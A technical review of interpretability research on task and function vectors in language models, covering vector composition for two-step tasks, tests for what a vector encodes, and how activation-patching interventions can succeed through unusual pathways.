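These results suggest that much of the vector means "translate" without specifying the language. But a change in rank is a weak measure because, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word that moves from rank 10,000 to 5,000 is still far from the top. Part of the gain could also come from a general signal to give a single word related to the query. Inserting an antonym vector into the same prompts would test this.

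The vector may still contain information about the target language. Todd and colleagues' French vector often made GPT-J produce the correct French word in English sentences that did not mention French. An average over the French, German and Spanish vectors can't show this preference. Subtracting the German vector from the French one would be the clearest test. If the difference favours French words over German ones, the full vector contains both a shared translation signal and a smaller signal for the language.

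*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that, in its larger models, function vectors from Spanish examples raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French examples did. The vectors were tested on ambiguous prompts that already contained French translations. A general signal for "foreign language" would therefore have been enough to produce this result, because the prompt itself indicated French.

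### Which changes of prompt matter

Nadaf found that changing a prompt's wording usually lowers a vector's accuracy by only a few percentage points. The vectors could still mix the rule with the answer format, because his templates all required the same kind of answer. A vector that contains "answer with one English word" does no harm in another prompt that requires one English word, but it becomes a problem when the answer should be a French word or the letter of an option. The amount of text that changes is therefore a poor predictor of how well a vector will transfer. Replacing an arrow with "The opposite of stone is" changes most of the prompt but not the form of the answer, whereas adding a list of lettered options changes what the model has to output.

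Switching from examples to instructions keeps the answer the same, but the model has to extract the rule from different tokens, so it is not surprising that different attention heads are involved. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from each kind of prompt worked less well with the other kind, and that the drop was larger for instruction vectors. Format may again explain part of this, since examples show what an answer looks like and an instruction does not.

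For capitalisation, a researcher could extract vectors from examples, instructions and multiple-choice questions, subtract from each the average vector for other tasks in the same format, and insert each result after "stone →". If they all produce "Stone", the vectors carry the rule in all three formats. If the multiple-choice vector still produces a bracket after the subtraction, the rule and the format are harder to separate than they would be if the vector were simply their sum.

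### One representation, several, or separate routes

The best evidence for a single shared representation comes from the lexical task heads, whose outputs had similar effects across prompt styles. Concept vectors also look alike across formats. But the lexical heads recover only a small part of performance on some tasks, and concept vectors do not work on their own. The model may therefore have a shared representation but rely mainly on something else to answer.

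Several partly shared representations would explain more of the findings. The sets of heads for instructions and for examples overlap well above chance but are far from identical, and function-vector heads can transfer information between formats even when their outputs look very different in each. On this reading, the model combines a common signal for the relation with information about the language, the answer format and the source of the rule.

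Another possibility is that examples and instructions use separate routes that meet only in the later layers, where the model produces the answer. The specialised demonstration heads and the benefit of adding both vectors fit this view, although some of that benefit comes from the extra strength of two vectors. Base models that can act on an instruction vector taken from another model also fit it, since they seem to have the later part of the route but no effective earlier part. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could have missed a common representation.

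Disabling attention heads would help show whether the two kinds of prompt use separate routes or partly shared representations. If the routes are separate, disabling the heads specific to demonstrations should lower few-shot accuracy and barely change accuracy with instructions, and disabling the heads specific to instructions should do the reverse. If the representations are partly shared, disabling the heads common to both should lower accuracy with both kinds of prompt. A small drop would be hard to interpret because other heads can compensate for the disabled ones, but a large drop with only one kind of prompt would be good evidence for separate routes.

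## Tasks made of two steps

To name the capital of the last country in a list, a model has to select the last country and then map it to its capital. If each step has its own representation, a researcher should be able to take the two representations from different tasks and combine them into a vector for the whole task, without demonstrations of that task.

### Vector arithmetic on tasks

Todd and colleagues tried this with function vectors. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", their four tasks have these answers:

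| | Copy the item | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

They extracted vectors for three of the tasks from demonstrations and calculated the fourth:

```
Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy
```

On the example list, the First-Capital vector alone should produce "Rome". Subtracting First-Copy from Last-Copy should leave an instruction to use the last item instead of the first. Adding this difference to First-Capital should therefore change the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

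The calculation works perfectly if each vector is the sum of a selection part s, a transformation part t and a part c that all the tasks share, such as the list format:

```
  Last-Copy      =  s_last  + t_copy    + c
+ First-Capital  =  s_first + t_capital + c
− First-Copy     =  s_first + t_copy    + c
-------------------------------------------
  result         =  s_last  + t_capital + c
```

If the two steps interact, so that the part for capitals depends on which item the model selects, the result will be wrong by the amount of the interaction.

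Todd and colleagues composed vectors this way for eight tasks, all using the last item of a list, and tested the vectors in GPT-J without demonstrations. The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of direct vectors, which come from demonstrations of the two-step task itself. For six tasks, it also shows the accuracy of the ordinary one-step vector on a single word.

| Second step | Single word, one-step vector | List, ten demonstrations | List, direct vector | List, composed vector |
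|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Product to company | | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Antonym | 48.2 | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The composed vector did better than the direct one on seven of the eight tasks, though by only one point for plurals. On three tasks it even did better than ten demonstrations. The most surprising result is for capital cities, where GPT-J can name the last country's capital far more often with the composed vector than with demonstrations. One possible reason is that the position is easier to infer from the Last-Copy demonstrations, where the answer appears in the list.

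The 60% score also suggests that the selection part contributed. With five countries in the list, a vector that meant only "name a capital" would be right about 20% of the time if the model chose among them evenly. But the model may tend to choose the last country anyway, because it is closest to the answer. Composing First-Capital from the other three vectors would be a stricter test, because the first country is farthest from the answer.

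### Whether selecting and transforming are separate

Todd and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic may work because the model uses separate mechanisms to select a word and to transform it, and a function vector can trigger each one. If the two steps are fully independent and selection succeeds, the composed vector should do about as well on a list as the one-step vector does on a single word. The comparison is rough because the single-word scores count only words that GPT-J could handle from demonstrations.

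The low score for past tenses is compatible with the suggestion, because the one-step vector was already weak on single words and a vector composed from it could be expected to be weak too. French is a counterexample. The one-step vector translated 44.7% of single words, and GPT-J translated the last item of a list 45% of the time from demonstrations, but the composed vector was right only 6% of the time. Antonyms show a similar drop, from 48.2% to 7%, but GPT-J did poorly on that task even with demonstrations. The rank-one limit on what a single vector can hold does not explain why the composed French vector did worse than the direct one, since both are single vectors.

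Todd and colleagues report only accuracy for these tasks, but the wrong answers would show which step failed. On the example list, "Rome" would mean the model transformed the wrong item, and "France" would mean it selected the right item but did not transform it. If most failures on the French task were untranslated last items, selection would still look separate, and the problem would lie in the translation part.

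### Whether models can combine rules at all

The competence check matters for two-step tasks too, because a model that can follow two rules separately may fail to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) tested whether models can combine two rules after seeing examples of each separately. They used an asterisk to mean "write the word in capitals" and brackets to mean "swap the two words", so the correct answer to "( * bell * ford )" was "FORD BELL".

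The table gives percentage accuracies for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In the first row, the two rules apply to different parts of the input ("684 cat" becomes "685 CAT"). In the other rows, they apply to the same words.

| Combined rules | Each rule alone | Both rules, after separate examples | Both rules, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, and add one to a number | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
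| Capitals and swap | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Capitals and sum of two numbers | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Swap and opposites | 100 and 65 | 0 | 37 |

The model could carry out the first three combinations almost perfectly after seeing combined examples. It could therefore apply both rules, and it failed after separate examples because it didn't work out that both applied. Selecting from a list and transforming the result is the harder kind of combination, because the second step acts on the output of the first.

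Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 models on the same tasks, with prompts that mixed single-rule examples and examples of the rules combined. Adding combined examples helped, but adding single-rule examples usually lowered accuracy. The models often applied only one of the rules, for instance giving the opposites without swapping them, and more examples of a rule made this error more likely for that rule. Adding single-rule examples had little effect when the combined examples and the query used a different symbol from them, so which examples the models followed apparently depended largely on the symbols.

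This may explain how adding vectors can succeed where a prompt fails. A model given separate examples tends to follow one set of them, whereas a sum of vectors supplies both parts at once. Running both experiments on the same tasks would test this explanation.

Combined examples don't always solve the problem either. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models ten examples of a two-step task, such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They counted only queries for which the model could do each step separately. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still failed on 20 to 100% of them, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest. It was 18% for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, and 49% for GPT-4o, which does not.

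These tasks are difficult partly because the examples never show the intermediate result. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) trained transformers on artificial tasks that included compositions of functions. When the models had to write the intermediate value before the answer, even the smallest one could do the task. Writing it after the answer helped only the larger models. But Liu and colleagues found that showing intermediate results in the combined examples did not reliably help when the prompt also contained separate examples, because the models could match the separate examples to the wrong step.

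### Several vectors for one task

Some tasks may have no single task vector. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. The tasks come from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, and include classifying, rewriting and generating text. They applied the state-replacement method to Llama-3-8B, using prompts with seven examples. Another language model graded the answers because many of the tasks have no single correct output.

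On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the vectors worked best at layer 15 of 32. They worked well for some tasks, such as turning a sentence into a command, but failed on others that the model could do from examples. One such task was to label every word in a sentence with its part of speech, but with the vector the model only repeated the sentence.

To find out why, Tikhonov and colleagues designed a task with three parts. The model had to read a description of a car and write out its colour, city and model in a fixed format:

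```
{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}
```

They compared the usual vector, taken from the arrow, with a series of vectors, one for each point in the answer. For the colour, they took the state at the colon after "color" in the last example and put it at the same colon in the new answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

| Next token | No vector | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching point |
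|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow had almost no effect, whereas the others raised every probability a lot. The results for the field names are weak evidence of a rule, because the word "color" also came next in the example that supplied the vector, so the vector could simply have contained that word. The results for the values are more convincing because the example described a different car. Its state had to contain something like "give the colour" for the model to find the right colour in the new description. In an example shown in full, only the state from the colour's own colon produced the correct colour.

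These subtasks are independent, however. The model doesn't need the colour to find the city, and it writes each result before moving on to the next. To turn a list of countries into "Paris", by contrast, it has to select a country and then find its capital before it writes anything. So the experiment shows that a model can use different vectors for different parts of a long answer, but not that it uses separate vectors for the steps it completes before writing a one-word answer.

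### Vectors for negated sentences

Understanding a negated sentence also takes at least two steps: finding the negation word and working out which part of the sentence it affects (its scope). In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on both steps, using review sentences containing word combinations that did not occur in the demonstrations. For "I do not call customer service often", the answer to the first task is "not". In the second task, "not" is already marked in the input, and the model must give the scope in one of several formats, such as the whole phrase, the sentence with brackets around the scope, or only the scope's last word ("often").

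When a vector was inserted into prompts without demonstrations, GPT-J found the negation word with about 90% accuracy and Qwen3-4B with about 80%. Accuracy for scope was between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, the format and the type of vector. These figures include only sentences for which the model had answered correctly after ten demonstrations.

As with word length, guessing may explain part of the success with negation words, since the only possible answers were "not", "no" and "n't". With demonstrations, the models found the right word 62.0% and 64.3% of the time, slightly less often than a simple baseline (64.7%). Reporting the vector's accuracy separately for each negation word would show whether it only makes one answer more likely.

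The failures with scope come partly from the models themselves. With demonstrations, Qwen3-4B wrote out the whole scope correctly 76.0% of the time but gave its last word correctly only 32.6% of the time. GPT-J scored 56.9% and 24.5% on the same two formats. Anyone who has the whole scope can read off its last word, so the extra step of selecting that word seems to have caused the difficulty. This doesn't explain the vectors' low scores, because the researchers had already removed the sentences that the models got wrong. The researchers suggest that answers of several words may be hard to trigger with a vector, or that the models have only a weak grasp of scope. They did not try to build a scope vector from simpler ones, so the experiment tests whether a vector works on new sentences, not whether vectors can be combined.

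### Who does the composing

Todd and colleagues compose the tasks themselves by adding vectors. Their success shows that the later layers can act on the sum, but not that GPT-J computes the same sum when given demonstrations of the two-step task. The composed vectors can't be identical to those extracted directly from such demonstrations, because their accuracies differ so much.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs that models work in steps, using 15 two-step tasks and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they blocked attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. One task was to find a word's antonym and then capitalize it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". The model could answer "slow", without the capital, when the blocking began at a fairly early layer, but it answered "Slow" when the blocking began later.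 The model therefore seems to obtain the rule for the first step in earlier layers than the rule for the second.

In another experiment, they averaged the hidden states from two-step prompts, put the average into zero-shot prompts for each step alone, and calculated

```
strength = (accuracy with vector − zero-shot accuracy) / (few-shot accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)
```

A strength of 1 means that the vector did as well as demonstrations of that step. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results:

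| Two-step task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Last item, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Last item, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective from a list, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The high scores in the first three rows do not show that the vector has separate parts, because a single country is a list with one item, and a vector for the whole Last-Capital task should produce that country's capital too. The low selection scores are also ambiguous, because a model that selects France and then answers "Paris" fails a test of selection alone.

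The last row is better evidence, because a vector for the whole task should turn an English word into the Spanish word for its opposite, which would be wrong on a test of English antonyms. The score of 0.91 means that at some layer the average state triggered the first step without the second. Yang and colleagues chose the best layer for each step separately, so the two steps may not have been present in the same state.

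They also applied the logit lens to the hidden states. On the task that gives capital cities in lower case, the ordinary spelling of the city ranked highest in the middle layers, and the lower-case version overtook it later. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar sequence in some tasks but not in others. For antonyms in Spanish, the English antonym appeared before the Spanish answer, but when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The intermediate result tended to be missing when the embeddings of the inputs and the output vectors of the answers differed by a roughly constant offset. In such cases, the model may have learned a direct link from input to answer and not need the intermediate step.

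The logit lens can miss an intermediate result, and a result it does show may play no part in the answer. A stronger test would change the intermediate result. Suppose a model is about to answer "Paris" for the list ending in France. If a researcher replaces only the part of the model's state that represents "France" with the corresponding part for "Japan", a model that works in steps should answer "Tokyo", even though the list still ends in France.

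The vector arithmetic suggests a similar test for the rule. Instead of adding vectors to an empty prompt, the researcher would change the state in a successful run with Last-Capital demonstrations:

```
h ← h − (Last-Copy − First-Copy)        predicted answer: Rome
h ← h − (First-Capital − First-Copy)    predicted answer: France
```

The first change should replace the selection step and keep the transformation, and the second should do the reverse. If both predictions held across many lists and transformations, the state the model builds from demonstrations would already contain both parts, and later layers would use them separately. If the model represents the task as a single unit, the changes should leave the answer "Paris" unchanged or produce an unrelated one.

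## Checking a claim about mechanism: three worked cases

Several mechanisms could explain how a vector makes a model turn "stone" into "Stone". To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs inputs for which they predict different answers. The first three cases below show how to look for such inputs when testing claims that a vector represents capitalising the first letter, choosing the last item or reporting a word's length. In each case, the model can do the task from demonstrations, and the vector already scores above the chance, random-vector and wrong-task baselines. All scores in these three cases are illustrative.

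### Capitalising the first letter

Suppose inserting a vector makes a model capitalise 80% of common words. The model could be using a learned link between a familiar word and its capitalised form, however the tokeniser splits them. It could also be mapping one token to another, such as "bl" to "Bl", and copying the rest of the word. Or it could be identifying the first letter and beginning the answer with the matching capital.

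To separate these explanations, the researcher independently varies whether the word is familiar and whether the tokeniser splits its capitalised form in the same place. The split of "blick" stays the same if only the first token changes, from "bl" to "Bl". If "pelican" splits into "pel" and "ican" but "Pelican" splits into "P" and "elican", "pel" has no capitalised partner to link to. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that each explanation predicts.

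| Test words | Link between words | Link between tokens | Rule about the first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, same split | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Familiar, different split | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Invented, same split | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Invented, different split | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Only the last row isolates the rule about letters. Scores of 80%, 70%, 65% and 15% would suggest that the model has both kinds of link but no general rule. The average over all the words, 58%, would hide this. The researcher also needs few-shot accuracy for each row, to tell whether a low score is due to a weak vector or to the model being poor at the task.

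Nadaf suggests that models may have learned character tasks by matching patterns in tokens rather than by following a step-by-step procedure. This could explain why capitalisation vectors worked better than he had predicted. His accuracy figures can't confirm his suggestion, but a test like the one above could.

The vector might also raise the score of every capitalised word. Todd and colleagues found that the tokens whose scores a function vector raises most often belong to the task's possible outputs, although these tokens alone were not enough to rebuild a working vector. If the prompt already leads the model to repeat "stone", a general preference for capitals would be enough to produce "Stone". The model's wrong answers help distinguish this preference from a rule that capitalises the first letter. A general preference should often produce other capitalised words, such as "River" or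 "Rock", whereas a failure of the rule is more likely to leave "stone" unchanged.

A further comparison uses a task that capitalizes only the second letter, as in "snake → sNake". The researcher inserts the vectors for both tasks after the same words and scores every output against both rules.

| Inserted vector | If vectors mean only "use a capital" | If vectors specify the letter |
|---|---|---|
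| First-letter capital | Snake 60%, sNake 1% | Snake 80%, sNake 1% |
| Second-letter capital | Snake 60%, sNake 1% | Snake 10%, sNake 45% |

The second-letter task is harder to trigger because the model has to write "s" before it writes the capital. A vector added only at the end of the prompt may have no influence by then, so the researcher should add it again at each new token. If the second-letter vector still fails, the comparison neither supports nor refutes the claim about first letters.

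### Choosing the last item

A vector extracted from lists of three could represent "last item", "third item" or "most recent word", since all three rules give the same answers there. It could also be just an instruction to pick something from the list. The following prompts separate these explanations:

```
A  plum, chair, river →
B  plum, chair, river, glove, lamp →
C  plum, chair, river, glove, lamp (seen on Tuesday) →
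```

| Explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last item of the list | river | lamp | lamp |
| Third item | river | river | river |
| Most recent word | river | lamp | Tuesday |
| Any item of the list | each item 33% | each item 20% | each item 20% |

Suppose the model answers "river" 90% of the time on A and "lamp" 75% of the time on B. These results rule out copying the third item as the main explanation, but they fit both copying the last item and copying the most recent word. If the model answers "Tuesday" 55% of the time on C and "lamp" only 30%, most of its success came from copying the most recent word. The researcher should vary the added words, because a model may avoid "Tuesday" only because it is in brackets or is a day.

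The researcher should also run the same prompts after the original demonstrations. Those demonstrations are ambiguous, so the model may infer "copy the most recent word" from them. If it answers "Tuesday" with both the demonstrations and the vector, the vector has preserved the rule the model inferred, but the researcher misnamed that rule. If it answers "lamp" with the demonstrations and "Tuesday" with the vector, the vector is missing some of the information the model used from the demonstrations.

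### Reporting a word's length

The inserted vector is the same for every word, so it cannot contain the length of "pelican". At most, it can represent the instruction to give a length, and some other part of the model has to find the number. The model could score well by counting letters, by guessing from the number of tokens, or by roughly estimating length from cues such as how common a word is or how it ends.

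One test uses 600 words, 100 of each length from three to eight letters. Each word is a single token, so the number of tokens gives no information about length. To check whether errors fall near the true length, the researcher measures the average distance between it and the model's answer. But a model that always answered "5" would never be more than three letters off, so the distance needs a baseline. The researcher can get one by shuffling the model's answers among the words and measuring the distance again.

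| Explanation | Exact | Within one letter | Average distance | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "5", or a guess from the number of tokens | 17% | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A random number from 3 to 8 | 17% | 44% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A rough sense of length | 40% | 85% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting letters | 90% | 100% | 0.1 | 1.9 |

If shuffling makes no difference, the answers are unrelated to the words, even if half the answers are within one letter of the correct length. A large difference shows that the model has some information about length, but not that it counts letters.

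The converse test keeps the number of letters fixed and varies the number of tokens. For example, the researcher can use only seven-letter words, half of which the tokeniser keeps whole and half of which it splits in two. A guess from the number of tokens might give "5" for the whole words and "8" for the split ones, while counting letters would give "7" for both. To separate counting from a rough estimate of length, the researcher can then compare words of different lengths that are equally common and have the same ending.

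### How a successful intervention can mislead

These tests use only the model's answers, so they can show which rule the answers follow after an intervention, but not whether the intervention works through the pathway the model uses when it has demonstrations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can produce the expected answer through a different pathway.

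They studied a form of activation patching that changes a state along only one direction v, a vector of length one. It gives the state h the same component along v as a state h′ from another prompt:

```
h_new = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v
```

For this to change the answer as intended, v must differ between the two prompts and must be able to influence the output. It seems natural to conclude that the model uses v to carry the information. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

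```
v = (d + s) / √2
```

Here d and s are at right angles and have length one. The direction d differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model responds to it, so it is causally disconnected. The direction s could change the output, but has the same value on both prompts, so it is dormant. Since s · h′ = s · h, the change to the state is

```
h_new − h = ½ (d · h′ − d · h) (d + s)
```

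The difference along d determines the size of the change, and half of it goes into s. The change along d has no effect, while the change along s activates a pathway that was inactive on both original prompts.

Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

```
hidden state = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3 = x
```

The network copies its input through the third unit. Its first unit is disconnected and its second unit is dormant. Now take the state for x = 1 and patch it from the state for x = 5 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

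```
h = (1, 0, 1),  h′ = (5, 0, 5)
h_new = (3, 2, 1)
output = 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5
```

The patch changes the output to 5 entirely through the second unit, and the third unit still contains 1. The output would also be 5 if the patch had copied the new input into the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names. If the sentence ends with "John gave a book to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction inside this block to reverse the signal. They trained a second direction in the residual stream after the same layer for comparison. They measured how much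 each patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average log-odds favored the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
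| The same, without the part that three key heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, but patching the whole block had almost none. If the block normally carried the signal, we would expect patching all of it to have a large effect too, unless other directions in the block cancelled it. Many directions in the block can be disconnected from its output, because the block compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 and must therefore ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which shows that such a direction can exist where the model has learned nothing.

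### The reply and what remains of the argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also reject a genuine representation. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third unit, with direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this shortened vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test. They conclude that normal activity will often extend into directions that don't affect later layers, and that the word "illusion" is misleading.

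The calculation is right, but it depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 5 again. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, and 2.6 without rescaling. The test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the suspicious one in this network because the network has only one output, so only one direction remains after removing everything that doesn't affect it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it gave clearly different results for the MLP block and the residual stream.

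Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a finding, because the patch reversed only 4.2% of the answers. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing any answer. That is a fair warning about the measure, but the change here was much larger. GPT-2 initially preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving the log-odds reduces that to about 6 to 1. Few answers reversed, but one component rarely reverses an answer alone when several contribute to the same signal.

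Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, to replace one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, with the other. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, and there may be many ways to do this that are unrelated to how the model stores facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

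So a disconnected part is a reason for suspicion but is not conclusive. The case against the direction in the MLP block is convincing mainly because patching the whole block had no effect and the method also succeeded with random weights.

### What this means for task vectors

Most task vectors are less exposed to this problem because researchers calculate them as averages rather than training them to produce an answer. Researchers also insert them into the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because every update at a token position passes through it. But an average can still activate an unusual pathway. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a small network that outputs class A if the sum of its three hidden units is positive. They add the difference between the average states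 for class A and class B to two class-B inputs.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, with the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, with the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both answers to A. For the first input, it acts through unit 3, which is never active on normal inputs. For the second, it acts through unit 1, which is also active for ordinary members of class A. A mean-difference vector can therefore have a 100% success rate while using the normal mechanism for only some inputs.

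Grant and colleagues also measured mean-difference patching in a language model and found that it moved the states away from their normal distribution. They consider some of these shifts harmless. A shift makes no difference if it has no effect on the later layers. An unusual pathway is also acceptable if the claim is only that the vector can control the output, but it is a problem if the claim is about how the model normally works. They recommend reporting how far the states have moved and testing the intervention in several contexts, because a shift that is harmless in one context may change the answer in another.

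The obvious check is to measure how far the changed state is from normal states. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this check in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could become active after an intervention. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

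Distance from normal states was a poor way to tell whether a success was genuine. On the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small shift can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

A test of the later layers did better. Adapted to capitalisation, it has four steps:

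1. Run many few-shot capitalisation prompts and record the range of values that each MLP neuron in the later layers takes at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.2%.
2. Insert the vector into a zero-shot prompt and measure how much the model prefers "Stone" to "stone", as the difference between their scores before conversion to probabilities.
3. Repeat the run, but keep each later neuron within its recorded range.
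4. Calculate how much of the preference disappears, compared with a typical preference in ordinary runs.

```
reliance on unusual activity = (preference − preference with limits) / typical preference
```

If the preference falls from 4.0 to 3.6 and a typical preference is 4.0, the reliance is 0.1 and the result hardly depends on unusual activity. If it falls to 0.4, the reliance is 0.9, and most of the success comes from neurons working outside their normal range. (These numbers are illustrative.)

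Liu and Chen scored each test by how well it ranked successes through planted pathways above genuine ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. A version that also compares combinations of neurons with those in normal runs did better in some models, but not reliably in all.

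In unmodified models, unusual activity accounted for more than a typical preference in at most 0.8% of successful interventions by standard methods, including mean-difference patching. This is reassuring, but when Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways that kept each neuron within its range, it detected at most 2.6% of them. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss an unusual pathway through attention heads.

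Training a direction seems riskier than averaging. When planted pathways visibly affected individual neurons, trained directions relied mainly on those pathways in 81 to 100% of their successes on the pronoun task. Large scaling factors also call for caution with task vectors, because they can push a state well beyond anything the model normally produces.

A vector may also work about equally well in two models but affect them differently. Nadaf found that adding a vector in Mistral models could make the right answer much more visible to the logit lens in intermediate layers. In Llama and Gemma models, adding one changed this very little on the tasks where the vector worked and the lens had failed. He takes this as evidence for two mechanisms, but it could also mean that the lens decodes some models' intermediate states better than others'.

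### A traced mechanism for selecting from a list

To explain how a model carries out a task, researchers have to identify the intermediate steps and show that changing them has the expected effects. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, did much of this for selecting an item by category. Their prompts give Llama-70B a list and then a question, such as which item is a fruit. They propose the following steps:

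1. While the model processes the list, early layers add information about meaning to each item, for example that a plum is a fruit.
2. At the end of the question, certain attention heads in the middle layers form a search vector that represents the criterion "fruit".
3. These heads compare the search vector with the key of each item and attend to the item that matches.
4. Later layers turn the selected item into an answer in the required form.

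A head's attention to item i depends on the search vector q and the item's key k_i:

```
attention to item i ∝ exp(q · k_i / √n)
```

where n is the number of values in q. So if q represents the criterion and k_i the item's meaning, changing either one should change the model's choice in a predictable way.

The researchers first changed the criterion by taking search vectors from a prompt about fruit and putting them into a prompt with a different list and a question about vehicles. Changing one head was often not enough, because other heads counteracted it. They therefore trained a selection procedure to find a small group of heads that worked together, which they call filter heads. When they replaced the search vectors of 79 heads, the model ranked the fruit highest among the listed items in 86% of cases. It still did so in 80% when the list in the fruit prompt contained no fruit, so the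 search vectors cannot merely have carried over a particular answer.

To test the keys, they then swapped those of the fruit and an unrelated item after replacing the search vectors. The model now chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. This is strong evidence for the comparison in step 3, because the fruit was still in the list and the question about fruit was still in the search vectors.

Finally, they disabled the heads by allowing the last token to attend only to the start-of-text marker in those heads. The table shows percent accuracy on questions that the intact model answered correctly. They selected the heads separately for each task and disabled random heads as a control.

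| Task | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Find the item in a category | 22.5 | 99.6 |
| Find the first item in a category | 13.1 | 97.3 |
| Find the last item in a category | 9.2 | 99.4 |
| Count the items in a category | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Say whether a category is present | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Heads identified using categories of objects also worked for people's professions (84%), but less well for nationalities (50%) and hardly at all for finding a word that rhymes (4%). These heads respond to meaning, so they are unlikely to explain a task that depends on spelling. They also don't explain how a model chooses the last item of an ordinary list. The experiments on first and last items involve a category too, and the researchers traced how the model finds the matching items but not how it chooses among them by position.

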